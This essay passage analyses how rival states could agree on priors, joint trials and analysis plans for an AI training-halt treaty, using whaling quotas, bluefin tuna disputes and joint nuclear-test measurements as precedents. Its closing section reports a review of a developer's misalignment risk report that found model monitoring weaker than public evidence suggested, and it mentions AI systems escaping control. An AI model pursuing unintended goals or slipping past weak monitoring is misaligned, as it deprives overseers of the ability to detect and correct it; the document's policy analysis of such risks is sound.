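A result is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the state that produced it. If Blue wants to keep training and its own trial finds danger, Green has no reason to suspect that Blue rigged it, so the result keeps its full factor of 16. But Green would discount a reassuring result from Blue. A negative result that Green fully trusted would lower its probability of danger from 40% to 12%. If Green thought there was a 20% chance that Blue had rigged the trial to come out negative, that probability would fall only to 20%.

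Repeating the trial helps only if someone other than Green does it. If Blue thinks that a state willing to rig one trial would rig two, a second positive result from Green raises the factor from 3.50 to just 3.52. A positive result from Blue's own repeat would raise the factor to 56 and Blue's probability of danger to 86%.

However, separate trials can also widen the states' disagreement. Suppose Green's trial is positive and Blue's is negative, and each state trusts its own trial completely but thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival rigged the other. Blue's probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 8%, and Green's rises from 40% to 80%. This could happen even if neither state cheated, because two honest trials with 80% power disagree 32% of the time when a model is dangerous.

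A joint trial avoids competing results. Scientists from both states would recruit the volunteers, supervise the sessions and score the samples together, much as American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions together in 1988. They would also have to check that the volunteers were using the right model. If its owner could supply a weakened copy, even a flawless trial could fail to show what the real model can do. Each state could then repeat the trial at home, with observers from the other, so that both had a result they trusted and neither could easily dismiss the other's.

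### Randomizing for a hostile audience

Joint teams would still have to decide which volunteers get AI. Random assignment is standard in medicine, but it is hard to justify for someone with a single prior, because they can always find a particular assignment they consider at least as informative as drawing lots.

Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, imagine a school superintendent who believes that family background matters far more than schooling and who can place one child in a private school and one in a public school. She learns most by sending a poor child to the private school and a privileged child to the public one, because she would be astonished if the poor child did much better. But a colleague who thinks that public schools harm privileged children could explain that result without crediting the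 private school, so a design chosen to suit her prior would not persuade him.

*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general model. The experimenter wants a design that works well under her own prior, but she must also satisfy an audience with other priors, and she judges the design by the least favorable of these. If she cares little about the audience or has few participants, she should choose the assignment herself. If the audience matters and the sample is large enough, she should randomize, because any fixed assignment has a pattern that someone in the audience could object to under their prior, and random assignment removes it.

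In this model the experimenter compares two treatments and gives everyone the one with the higher success rate. With N participants in a standard randomized trial, the expected success rate falls short of the best possible one by at most 1/√N, whatever the prior, or about 4 percentage points for 600 people. This bound doesn't apply directly to Blue and Green, because they are asking whether AI at least doubles success. It would also be a weak guarantee for a task that only 5% of novices complete. But Blue and Green are each other's hostile audience, so the reason for randomizing still applies.

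The assignment has to be truly random. Banerjee and colleagues warn that sorting people by the alphabet or the time of day gives no protection against a determined skeptic. But they would let a computer draw up to 100 random assignments, or as many as there are participants if that is fewer, and let the parties pick the one they like best. This weakens the guarantee only slightly. Blue and Green could use it to avoid an assignment that puts most of the people with laboratory experience in one group.

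Blue and Green would have to agree on the procedure before seeing the final assignment because, as Banerjee and colleagues note, someone will probably find a reason to object once people examine the actual groups. The model also assumes that the experimenter is honest. If the worry is fraud, verifiable procedures matter more than randomization, according to the 2016 chapter. Blue and Green need both randomization and verifiable procedures, so the public randomness beacon in the 2025 laboratory trial is a useful precedent.

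### Sealing the analysis

An analysis plan protects the trial after the data arrive. In the 2016 chapter, Banerjee and colleagues point out that such a plan would add nothing if the audience had all the data and unlimited time to study them, because a suspicious reader could redo the analysis. Government statisticians may come close to having that access and time, but ministers will see only a few numbers, and they need to know that nobody picked those numbers because of what they showed.

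The main halt calculation would have to be public from the start, since it is part of the agreement. For additional checks, each state could write a secret plan and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The states would reveal the plans only after the data were final. A rival that wanted to tamper with the trial would not know which checks to fool, and neither state could add a new test afterward because it disliked the result.

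Plans can also be too rigid. Banerjee and colleagues describe a study of polio vaccinators in Pakistan in which the researchers had registered a model of how people weigh the present against the future. They felt bound to use it even after the data showed it was wrong. The 2016 chapter recommends allowing changes as long as researchers register them. Blue and Green would need a stricter rule, under which both sign any change before anyone learns which volunteers had AI. This rule could have allowed the 2025 team's late change to its criterion for producing virus.

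## Have rival states ever settled a dispute over a prior?

Rival states have agreed to use a formula that contains priors, but they have apparently never agreed on what to believe. The International Whaling Commission, whose members include whaling nations and countries that want whaling to end, accepted a Bayesian formula for whale quotas in the early 1990s. Japan, Australia and New Zealand disputed tuna quotas for more than a decade before they adopted a fixed rule. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the size of Soviet nuclear tests until they measured two explosions together.

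### A Bayesian formula for whale quotas

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. Its earlier quota system had compared the size of each whale stock with its most productive level, but for many stocks scientists knew neither figure. The commission asked its Scientific Committee for a safer system. According to *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales* (Øien, Biuw and colleagues, 2024), it wanted stable quotas, a low risk of depleting any stock, and the highest sustainable catch.

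The committee produced the Revised Management Procedure. At its center is the Catch Limit Algorithm, which needs only the record of past catches and a series of survey estimates of the population. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, give the formulas. The algorithm assumes that a whale population changes like this:

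next year's population = P − catch + 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − (P / P₀)²)

P is this year's population, P₀ is the population before whaling, and μ is the stock's productivity. The population doesn't grow when it is at its original size, and its percentage growth rate is higher the further it falls below that size.

The algorithm has three unknowns, and its prior treats every value in a fixed range as equally plausible.

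| Unknown | Range of the prior | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (μ) | 0 to 0.05 | The largest sustainable catch is between nothing and about 4.7% of the stock a year |
| Depletion (D) | 0 to 1 | The stock is anywhere between extinct and untouched |
| Survey bias | 0 to 1.67 | Surveys may miss nearly every whale or count two thirds too many |

If the true values were known, the quota would be zero for a stock at or below 54% of its original size. Above that, it would be:

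quota = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

For 100,000 whales with a productivity of 0.02, this gives 1,560 a year if the stock is at 80% of its original size and 360 if it is at 60%.

Because the true values are uncertain, the algorithm calculates a posterior distribution for this quota and picks a percentile of it, typically the 41st. When the percentile is below the 50th, greater uncertainty lowers the quota. If the distribution were roughly normal with a mean of 600 whales, the 41st percentile would be about 555 with a standard deviation of 200 and about 509 with a standard deviation of 400.

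The 54% cutoff adds a stronger safeguard. The quota is zero if the posterior gives at least a 41% chance that the stock is below the cutoff. The uniform prior puts that chance at 54%, so no whaling is allowed until survey data bring it below 41%.

### Why nobody had to believe the priors

These priors would be hard to defend as statements of belief, because they treat a nearly extinct stock and an untouched one as equally plausible, even where whalers have taken very few animals.

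The whale algorithm also treats survey data unusually. It raises their likelihood to the power 1/16, which has the same effect as making every standard error four times as large. Power priors in medicine discount old data this way, but the whale algorithm discounts all its survey data, including the newest. *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*, the Norwegian government's scientific advice on minke whales (Biuw and Øien 2026), reports an estimate of 80,407 whales in the northeast Atlantic for 1996 to 2001, with an error of 15%. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 60,000 to 108,000, but the algorithm treats the estimate as if the interval ran from about 25,000 to 260,000. Nobody thought the surveys were that imprecise, but the discount keeps quotas from jumping with each new count.

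The committee judged such settings by how they performed in simulations. A computer first assumes facts about a whale stock, such as that it breeds slowly and that past whaling has already depleted it. It then generates surveys with realistic errors and gives them to the algorithm, which sets a quota without access to the assumed facts. The computer removes the whales that the quota allows, lets the rest breed, and repeats the process for 100 simulated years.

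Cooke (1999) explains in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* that it makes more sense to assess the whole procedure than any one quota, because the risk of a quota depends on how people will choose the later ones. (This is not Roger Cooke, who devised the method for weighting experts.) Butterworth, a fisheries scientist, contrasts this approach with the traditional one, in which scientists first settle on a "best" assessment of the stock and then base a quota on it.

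The final contest had five candidate procedures. *The RMP's Catch Limit Algorithm* (David 2006), a blog post from Japan, reproduces the committee's account of the contest. The developers ran each candidate at three levels of caution through 12 main trials, and the committee compared the results on 18 summary statistics. Eight of these measured risk to the whales, mostly by how low the population fell during the century. In extra trials, a candidate only had to perform "acceptably". The stocks assumed in the trials included some that could sustain a yearly catch of 1%, 4% or 7%. In 1991 the committee chose the procedure that Cooke had proposed.

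Countries that disagreed about how fast whales bred did not have to persuade each other, because the same procedure had to do tolerably well in both the 1% and the 4% trials. Those that believed whales bred slowly could check in the 1% trials whether the stock survived, while those that believed they bred faster could check in the 4% trials how many whales they would be allowed to catch.

They still had to agree on which scenarios to test. A procedure that passes at a yield rate of 1% may fail at 0.5%, and a single trial with an extreme assumption can force quotas down everywhere. By 2007 the Scientific Committee was reviewing the range of yield rates, and it postponed discussion of a Norwegian proposal for a less cautious version of the procedure until that review was complete. The committee also had to judge how plausible each scenario was, which amounts to setting a prior. For most purposes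 a rough judgment was enough, because a scenario only had to be plausible enough to include.

### The political choice of 0.72

The three levels of caution were "tunings" of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72. These numbers refer to one simulated stock with a maximum sustainable yield of only 1% (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006). At a tuning of 0.72, the median population in that simulation ends the century at 72% of the level its environment can support.

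Scientists usually change the tuning by changing which percentile of the posterior the algorithm uses. Like the probability threshold c in a halt rule, the tuning therefore sets how much risk to accept without changing the priors.

The committee considered all three tunings acceptable and left the choice to the commission, where governments vote. The commission chose 0.72, the most cautious. This was a sensible way to divide the work, because the choice between more whales and more whale meat depends on values, which can't be derived from population models.

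In the account David quotes, the committee says it used 0.72 only to compare candidates on equal terms, and that its reference trial was "relatively extreme". With a 4% yield rate, the simulated population ended up considerably higher. Many people have since taken 0.72 for a target, and Biuw and Øien still describe the tuning as a long-term goal for the stock. Butterworth, also quoted by David, complained that the procedure was "so conservative that it will waste much of a potential harvest".

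### Accepted by the commission but not put into use

The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the finished procedure as the main scientific part of a wider scheme. It noted that nobody should modify the procedure without the commission's instructions. It also stated that the procedure "should not be implemented" until every part of the wider scheme was in the Schedule, the binding annex to the whaling convention.

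The hardest missing part was a system of inspection and observation. The members had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. The algorithm treats the catch record as exact, so false records could make quotas unsafe even if they had looked safe in simulation. In the resolution, the members asked the committee to investigate past catch data and work out what the findings meant for future trials.

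Talks on the wider scheme reached an impasse in 2006. *Frozen in Time* (Altherr, O'Connell and colleagues, 2016), a report published by three animal-protection groups, puts most of the blame on Norway, Iceland and Japan. It says that countries that favored conservation wanted independent international observers on every whaling vessel, while Norway wanted national inspectors, with IWC observers on only some ships. The two sides also disagreed about who would pay and whether observers could report violations in real time.

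Whaling nations have a different explanation. Morishita and Goodman, in an article from Japan's Institute of Cetacean Research, argue that science has had little effect on the commission's decisions. They point out that the commission adopted the moratorium even though its scientists had not advised that conservation required one. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and both may be partly right. A government that opposes commercial whaling in principle has no reason to finish a scheme that would permit it, even if the quotas were safe.

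The commission does use procedures of this kind where its members accept the hunt. Simulation testing has produced actual catch limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling, but only potential limits for commercial whaling (Punt, 2014). The commission adopted such a procedure for bowhead whales in 2002 and for gray whales in 2004. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2024) describes the commercial procedure as adopted but not yet implemented.

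### How Norway changed the tuning

Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, as the whaling convention allows, so the ban did not bind it. Norway suspended commercial whaling after the 1987 season and resumed in 1993, using a variant of the IWC's procedure to set its own quotas.

At first Norway generally used the commission's tuning of 0.72. Altherr and colleagues report that Norway moved to 0.66 in 2001, then to 0.62, and to 0.60 by 2006. They say the first two changes came when the old tuning would have led to a lower quota, in 2001 because of the high share of females in past catches and later because of a lower population estimate. Biuw and Øien confirm the move from 0.72 to 0.60 but don't say why Norway made it.

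| Year | Tuning, according to Altherr and colleagues | Basic quota | Quota with unused whales carried over | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.72 | 232 | 655 | 487 |
| 2001 | 0.66 | 549 | 549 | 552 |
| 2005 | 0.62 | 549 | 796 | 639 |
| 2006 | 0.60 | 1,052 | 1,052 | 544 |
| 2015 | 0.60 | 885 | 1,286 | 660 |

The quotas and catches come from Biuw and Øien. The tuning can explain only part of the increase, because the algorithm also received new survey and catch data. Øien and colleagues say the quota falls roughly linearly as the tuning rises from 0.60 to 0.72. If so, lowering the tuning from 0.62 to 0.60 could raise a quota by at most a fifth, but the basic quota nearly doubled in 2006.

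The IWC's *Resolution 2001-5* (2001) called on Norway to reconsider its "less conservative" tuning and to stop whaling altogether. Norway did neither.

Norway's use of 0.60 stayed within the scientific advice but overrode the commission's political choice. The Scientific Committee had offered 0.60 as one of its three acceptable options, and the commission, not the committee, turned it down. Altherr and colleagues nevertheless call Norway's decision an abuse of the procedure and say that 0.60 was below a figure that the committee had rejected. The committee still uses 0.60 when it tests the procedure for a particular species and region. IWC guidelines call for 100 simulations at 0.60 and 100 at 0.72, which serve as benchmarks for acceptable and borderline performance.

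Norway also tried to change the algorithm through the commission's own process. Altherr and colleagues report that the committee began reviewing a Norwegian amendment in 2004 and found its conservation performance "unacceptable" in 2015. The committee could thus use simulation testing to reject a change that a member wanted, though the review took 11 years.

Norway also departs from the procedure in a way that has attracted less attention. The procedure lets whalers carry unused quota into the next year within a small area, but Norway pools several small areas in the northeast Atlantic and carries over the total. By the end of 2025 this unused quota had reached 724 whales, more than the region's basic annual quota of 664. Biuw and Øien warn that the IWC's simulations never tested this arrangement, so nobody knows whether it is sustainable. They asked the Scientific Committee to test it, but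 recommended that Norway continue it in 2026.

The practical stakes are now small, since Norwegian whalers caught only 429 minke whales in 2025 out of a total quota of 1,406. The system's cost may be a bigger threat to it. Øien and colleagues write that such a small hunt can no longer justify the surveys, and that few experts understand the simulation trials well enough to run them.

Japan and Iceland have made the same choice as Norway. Japan left the whaling convention on June 30, 2019, and *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, uses the Norwegian computer code with a tuning of 0.60. *Minke whale Balaenoptera acutorostrata*, by Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, applies the same algorithm and tuning. All three countries thus kept a formula they had helped develop through the IWC but dropped the level of caution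 their opponents had voted for.

### The tuna in the empty squares

Southern bluefin tuna sell for high prices in Japan, and by the 1980s fishing had badly depleted the stock. Japan, Australia and New Zealand cut their combined quota to 11,750 tonnes in 1989. A convention that took effect in 1994 created a joint commission in which each country had a veto. The three agreed that the spawning stock was close to its lowest recorded level but disagreed about whether it would recover. The commission struggled for almost a decade to agree on a catch limit because of uncertainty about the stock, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010).

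Much of the argument was about parts of the ocean where nobody was fishing. Scientists estimated the stock partly from the number of tuna that Japanese boats caught per hook, and the fleet had come to fish in fewer areas and months. Under one model, the abandoned squares held as many fish as the squares still in use, while under another they held none. Catch data from the fished squares couldn't show which was closer to the truth, so the scientists had to set priors by deciding how much weight to give each model.

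Suppose the optimistic model gives the stock an 80% chance of recovery and the pessimistic one gives it 20%. A country that puts three quarters of the weight on the optimistic model gets a 65% chance of recovery, and a country with the opposite weights gets 35%. The actual assessments combined many more assumptions, but the disagreement worked the same way. Japan's scientists gave more weight to models in which the stock would recover and thought the quota could rise, while Australian and New Zealand scientists were more pessimistic.

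Japan proposed to settle the matter by experiment, sending its boats to fish in the neglected areas and find out how many tuna were there. This would have produced relevant data, but it also meant catching and selling more fish from a depleted stock. Australia and New Zealand doubted that the design could answer the question and suspected that Japan mainly wanted a larger catch. When talks failed, Japan went ahead alone in 1998 with a pilot program that took roughly 1,460 tonnes beyond its normal quota. It resumed fishing under the program in 1999.

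Australia and New Zealand took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In August 1999 the tribunal ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas and to count any experimental catch against them, unless they agreed otherwise. The judges imposed these limits without deciding which scientific model was right. They said they could not conclusively assess the competing evidence, but that the state of the stock called for caution in the meantime.

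In August 2000 an arbitration panel decided by four votes to one that it had no jurisdiction, because the tuna convention did not let one party force the others into binding arbitration. The panel revoked the tribunal's order, which had lasted less than a year, and no court ever ruled on which weights were right.

The three governments then went back to the commission and brought in independent scientists to chair its scientific meetings and a panel of outside experts to join the discussions. The panel could help the national teams agree and, when they failed, give the commission its own view. This made it harder for a delegation to block a conclusion just by presenting a rival assessment.

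In 2002 the commission began work on what Kurota and colleagues call a management procedure, a set of rules agreed in advance for adjusting the quota as new monitoring data arrive. As with whales, scientists tested candidate rules on many simulated stocks. The members chose a procedure in 2005 but never used it. In 2006, reviews of the Japanese market and of tuna farming suggested that for years catches had been far higher than officially recorded. Scientists had used the official records to build the simulated stocks, so they had to rebuild the stocks. Japan accepted a cut in its annual quota from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes for five years.

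The commission finally adopted a procedure in Bali in 2011. The procedure aimed for a 70% probability that the spawning stock would reach 20% of its unfished size by 2035. It used catch rates and an aerial survey of young fish to set quotas. It normally set them for three years at a time and limited each change to 3,000 tonnes, so one surprising result could not drastically cut a fleet's catch.

The members still had to weight the models behind that 70%, but they now argued about the weights while testing a rule that would apply for years, instead of each time they set a quota. They also had a reason to be flexible, because the rule would lower quotas if the optimists proved wrong and raise them if the pessimists did. The total quota rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 17,647 in 2018.

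The Cape Town Procedure replaced the Bali Procedure in 2019. The aerial survey had ended, so the new procedure estimates the number of young fish by genetic tagging. It also uses DNA to find parents and their offspring in the catch, which helps estimate the number of adults. The target also changed, to a 50% probability of the stock reaching 30% of its unfished level by 2035. The commission replaced both the data and the target without returning to the quarrels of the 1990s.

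### How big was a Soviet nuclear test?

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the yields of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. They had worked out the relationship between seismic magnitude and yield largely from explosions in Nevada, where they knew the true yields.

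The main Soviet test site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on old, cold rock. The hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic energy. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces stronger seismic waves at a distance than one of the same yield in Nevada, so analysts had to subtract a correction from the magnitudes of Soviet tests. Estimates of this correction mostly ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units.

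That sounds small, but the magnitude scale is logarithmic. As an approximation, suppose the magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield. An analyst who makes no correction estimates a Soviet test at 400 kilotons. With a correction of k, the estimate becomes:

corrected yield = 400 / 10^(k / 0.8)

| Correction (k) | Estimated yield | Above the limit of 150? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 kilotons | Yes |
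| 0.2 | 225 kilotons | Yes |
| 0.3 | 169 kilotons | Yes |
| 0.35 | 146 kilotons | No |
| 0.4 | 126 kilotons | No |

The verdict changes at a correction of about 0.34. Individual estimates also had random errors, so even a country that kept to the limit would sometimes appear to exceed it.

The correction was a calibration constant, not a prior in the strict sense. Its true value depended on the rock, and a good enough measurement could find it. Until analysts had such a measurement, though, the correction worked like a prior. They had to choose a value from indirect evidence about the geology, and their choice could determine whether the same seismic record showed a violation.

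The dispute over the correction was largely inside the US government. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many seismologists, including some who advised the Pentagon, thought the official correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of the largest Soviet tests by about 20%. Senior Pentagon officials remained skeptical. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the tests were consistent with the limit. They all worked for the same country and could see much the same data, but an accusation of cheating also helped those who opposed further limits on testing.

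The 1974 treaty required each side to give the other the yields and locations of past explosions at its test sites, which would have allowed both to calculate the correction. But they were to exchange these data only when they ratified the treaty. The United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration refused to do so without better means of checking Soviet yields, so the exchange stalled.

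The first progress on the ground came in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the test site. The stations gave American scientists direct evidence of how well the local rock carried seismic waves, though they didn't reveal the yield of any Soviet explosion.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada on August 17 and one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Each side sent a team to the other's test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. Soviet scientists made their own measurements. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions, so the scientists could compare seismic magnitudes with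 yields that both sides had measured at close range. The two governments also exchanged data on earlier tests.

A new protocol followed in June 1990. When one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure the yield on site and use seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site. The treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

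### What the parties agreed on

| | Whales | Tuna | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed quantity | How fast whales breed and how depleted they are | How much weight to give each stock model | How much to correct for Soviet geology |
| What the parties agreed on | A simulation-tested formula, with a tuning chosen by vote | A simulation-tested rule for changing quotas | Joint measurements and a right to make more |
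| Who did the technical work | The IWC's Scientific Committee | National scientists and an outside panel | Scientists from both governments |
| What broke down | Talks on inspection, and later Norway's acceptance of the tuning | Annual quota talks, then the first tested procedure | Ratification |

The nuclear dispute was the easiest to settle by measurement, because the rock under Semipalatinsk would be the same for the next test. The breeding rate of whales may also stay fairly stable, but measuring it could take decades of surveys, and the whalers wanted quotas sooner. A tested formula let the IWC's scientists recommend quotas without knowing the breeding rate.

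Bad records did at least as much damage as bad priors. Soviet whalers had hidden their catches, and the first tuna procedure failed because it relied on false official figures. A simulation can include false reporting if someone thinks of it, but the fishing nations had little reason to suggest it.

The tuna commission had an advantage over the IWC because all its members wanted to keep fishing. Each would lose if the stock collapsed and could expect a larger quota if it recovered. Some IWC members wanted no commercial whaling at all, so they had nothing to gain from a better formula.

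## Who could set the prior in a halt agreement?

The whaling and tuna commissions spent years testing formulas. Blue and Green could instead average their own priors, which would be quicker. Suppose Blue puts the probability that a new model is dangerous at 2% and Green puts it at 40%, so the treaty uses 21%. If the trial then produces seven successes among 40 volunteers, as in the original example, the posterior is 41%, which is below a threshold of 50%, so training continues.

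Green can change this by exaggerating. If it reports 78%, the average is 40%, which is what Green really believes. The posterior rises to 64%, and training stops. Blue can respond by reporting 0%, but Green then needs to report only 80% to get the same result. Blue has 2 percentage points of room below its true belief, while Green has 60 above its own. Both have a reason to exaggerate, but the treaty ends up with Green's prior. (With the logarithmic pool, Blue could win instead by reporting zero.)

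### A median with a fixed default

Hervé Moulin (1980) studied votes on a single number in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. He assumed that each voter has a favorite value and likes the outcome less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Voters with such preferences have no reason to lie if the outcome is the median of their votes. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes Moulin's general version of this rule, which adds fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones before taking the median.

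Two states need only one phantom vote. Suppose the treaty sets that vote at a default of 10% and uses the median of Blue's report, Green's report and the default as the prior. If Blue reports 2% and Green reports 40%, the prior is 10%. It stays at 10% even if Green raises its report to 100% or Blue lowers its report to zero. Blue could change the prior by reporting 30%, but that would raise it to 30%, and Blue wants it lower.

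The reports change the prior only when both states are on the same side of the default. The prior then moves to the report closer to the default. If new intelligence raises Blue's figure to 15% while Green's stays at 40%, the prior becomes 15%. Green can't push it higher, and Blue already has the number it wants.

Moulin showed that if a rule treats both states alike, gives neither a reason to lie, and never picks a number when both would prefer another, it must take the median of the two reports and a fixed default. That leaves only the default to choose. With a default of 0%, the treaty always uses the lower report, and with a default of 100% it always uses the higher one.

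Blue and Green would therefore disagree over the default. In the example with seven successes, any prior above about 28% leads to a halt, so a default of 10% would let training continue, as Blue wants, and a default of 30% would stop it, as Green wants. They would have the same disagreement over the 2025 laboratory trial, where a prior centered above a risk ratio of about 1.6 leads to a halt. A default based on the virologists' forecasts (1.3) would let training continue, while one based on the superforecasters' (2) would stop it.

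Another weakness is that Moulin's voters report what they want, which may not be what they believe. If Blue wants to avoid a halt no matter what, it would report a prior of zero, however dangerous it thinks the model is. Green might report 100% for similar reasons. The default would then decide every case.

A full prior also has a spread, and taking one median for the center and another for the spread would give states a reason to lie again. Jennings and colleagues cover votes on several numbers, but only where a voter's preference about one does not depend on the others. Here it does, because a wider spread makes danger more probable if the center is below the danger level and less probable if it is above. Fixing the spread in the treaty and having states report only the center would be simpler.

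### Can money buy an honest prior?

Forecasting tournaments often use a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters the most on average for reporting what they believe. One such rule deducts a share of a prize equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), some proper scoring rules give forecasters more reason than other rules do to gather information before reporting.

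A prize that motivates a forecaster would hardly influence a government. Suppose Blue privately believes 40% but reports 2%. The false report loses it 0.38², or about 14%, of the prize on average. If that report saves Blue from a halt that would cost it $100 billion, the prize would have to be almost $700 billion to make Blue report honestly.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes a payment that offsets the expert's own stake in the decision. Whoever pays must know roughly how large that stake is. Blue would have no reason to reveal how much it would lose from a halt, and would have an incentive to exaggerate the loss if it expected compensation.

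Scoring the forecast may also be impossible, because if a high prior leads to a halt, people may never learn what harm the AI model would have done. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. The paper's formal model includes an audit that is more likely to catch a large misreport than a small one, but no auditor can find out what a government believed.

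The parties could instead score forecasts of the next uplift trial's results, since those arrive whether or not training stops. This still wouldn't keep a government honest, but it could motivate individual experts on a panel that sets the prior to work harder.

### Choosing the studies

States can also skew a prior without misreporting anything, by choosing which studies to include. Suppose the treaty requires them to calculate the prior from published studies, weighting each by its precision. If they use only the 2025 laboratory trial, as Blue wants, the prior is centered on a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 6% probability of danger. If Green persuades Blue to add the computer study, with its fourfold uplift, the center rises to 3.3 and the probability to about 99%.

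A statistician would object that the two studies measured different things, but a negotiator could argue that both measured how much AI helps novices. The treaty would need a rule to settle that dispute. A median can't settle it as neatly, because the sides would be disagreeing over a list of studies rather than a single number that each wants higher or lower.

### Separate priors, with one key or two

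Blue and Green could each use their own prior. After the 2025 trial, Blue's probability of danger was 1% and Green's was 19%, on either side of the 10% threshold.

Letting either state trigger a halt favors the state that fears the models more or has less to lose from a pause, and it produces many needless halts. A state that had fallen behind could also claim to be alarmed whenever its rival was about to train a better model.

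This rule cannot deadlock, because a disagreement counts as a halt. Blue's only remedy is to leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting states withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Blue would then lose at most about four months of training to Green's false alarms, but Green would be protected from a dangerous model for only the same four months. Finke also mentions proposals in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. This would build the same rule into hardware, and leaving the treaty would not by itself let Blue use its chips again.

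If both states must agree to a halt, training continues after the 2025 trial. Blue gains, and the rule misses many dangerous models. Blue could block a halt by claiming a very low prior, without having to cheat in the trial. But the effect of a deadlock depends on what the treaty already forbids.

One example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to build AI far smarter than people. A council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the rules only by consensus. Each country could also veto the decisions of a technical body. But the treaty itself would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, so the need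 for consensus would protect Green, because a deadlock over raising that limit would leave the ban in place.

Scher and colleagues would also let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Blue and Green could copy this to give an alarmed state a short halt without a permanent veto. However, the volunteers in the 2025 laboratory trial needed eight weeks, so Green's halt would expire before a similar trial could test whether its alarm was justified. The parties would need a longer halt or a faster test.

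### A joint scientific body

Scientists from both states could instead agree on one prior. A simple compromise would center it midway between Blue's and Green's priors on the log scale, at a risk ratio of 1.41, and keep the same spread. After the 2025 trial, this prior gives a 6% probability of danger, so training continues. In trials as imprecise as that one, a halt rule using this prior would halt 47% of harmless models and miss 14% of those that double success.

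If the scientists take instructions from their governments, splitting the difference has the same weakness as averaging. Green's team could reverse the verdict by claiming a best guess slightly above 2.6 instead of 2. Blue's team could cancel this by claiming that AI makes novices worse. The body would work better if its members served long terms and could not be fired for disagreeing with their own government, though neither state could be sure that the other respected these protections.

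An evenly split body also needs a way to break ties, and a chair with a casting vote would greatly benefit whichever state could choose one. In Finke's proposal, a new organization has five years to set conditions for relaxing the limits on AI, which the states must then accept. Finke wants the states to have the final say because some will worry about AI more than others, and the organization might set conditions that are too strict or too lax. If the states can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. But an extension also needs their agreement, so a state that wants to resume training can reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to end.

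Finke found little precedent for tying the end of a treaty to evidence. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in the survey specifies conditions that would end the whole agreement. They mainly set out how a state can leave, often by citing "extraordinary events" that it judges for itself.

### An outside panel and the evidence it can't see

An outside panel would not take orders from either government, but both governments might reject its conclusions. Finke considers an expert council that would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and notes that states might disagree with it because they care about different harms, such as mass unemployment or AI systems that escape control, or because they are more or less cautious than the council. A panel that estimated only how much a model helps novices would avoid part of this problem, because the governments would still choose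 the danger level and the threshold.

Whoever chose the panelists could still largely decide the verdict, since virologists and superforecasters would reach opposite verdicts on the 2025 trial. A state could also influence the panel through its budget or by withholding evidence.

The work of METR, the nonprofit that helped with the 2025 trial, shows how much withheld evidence can matter. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied entirely on an internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

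Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival government with only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

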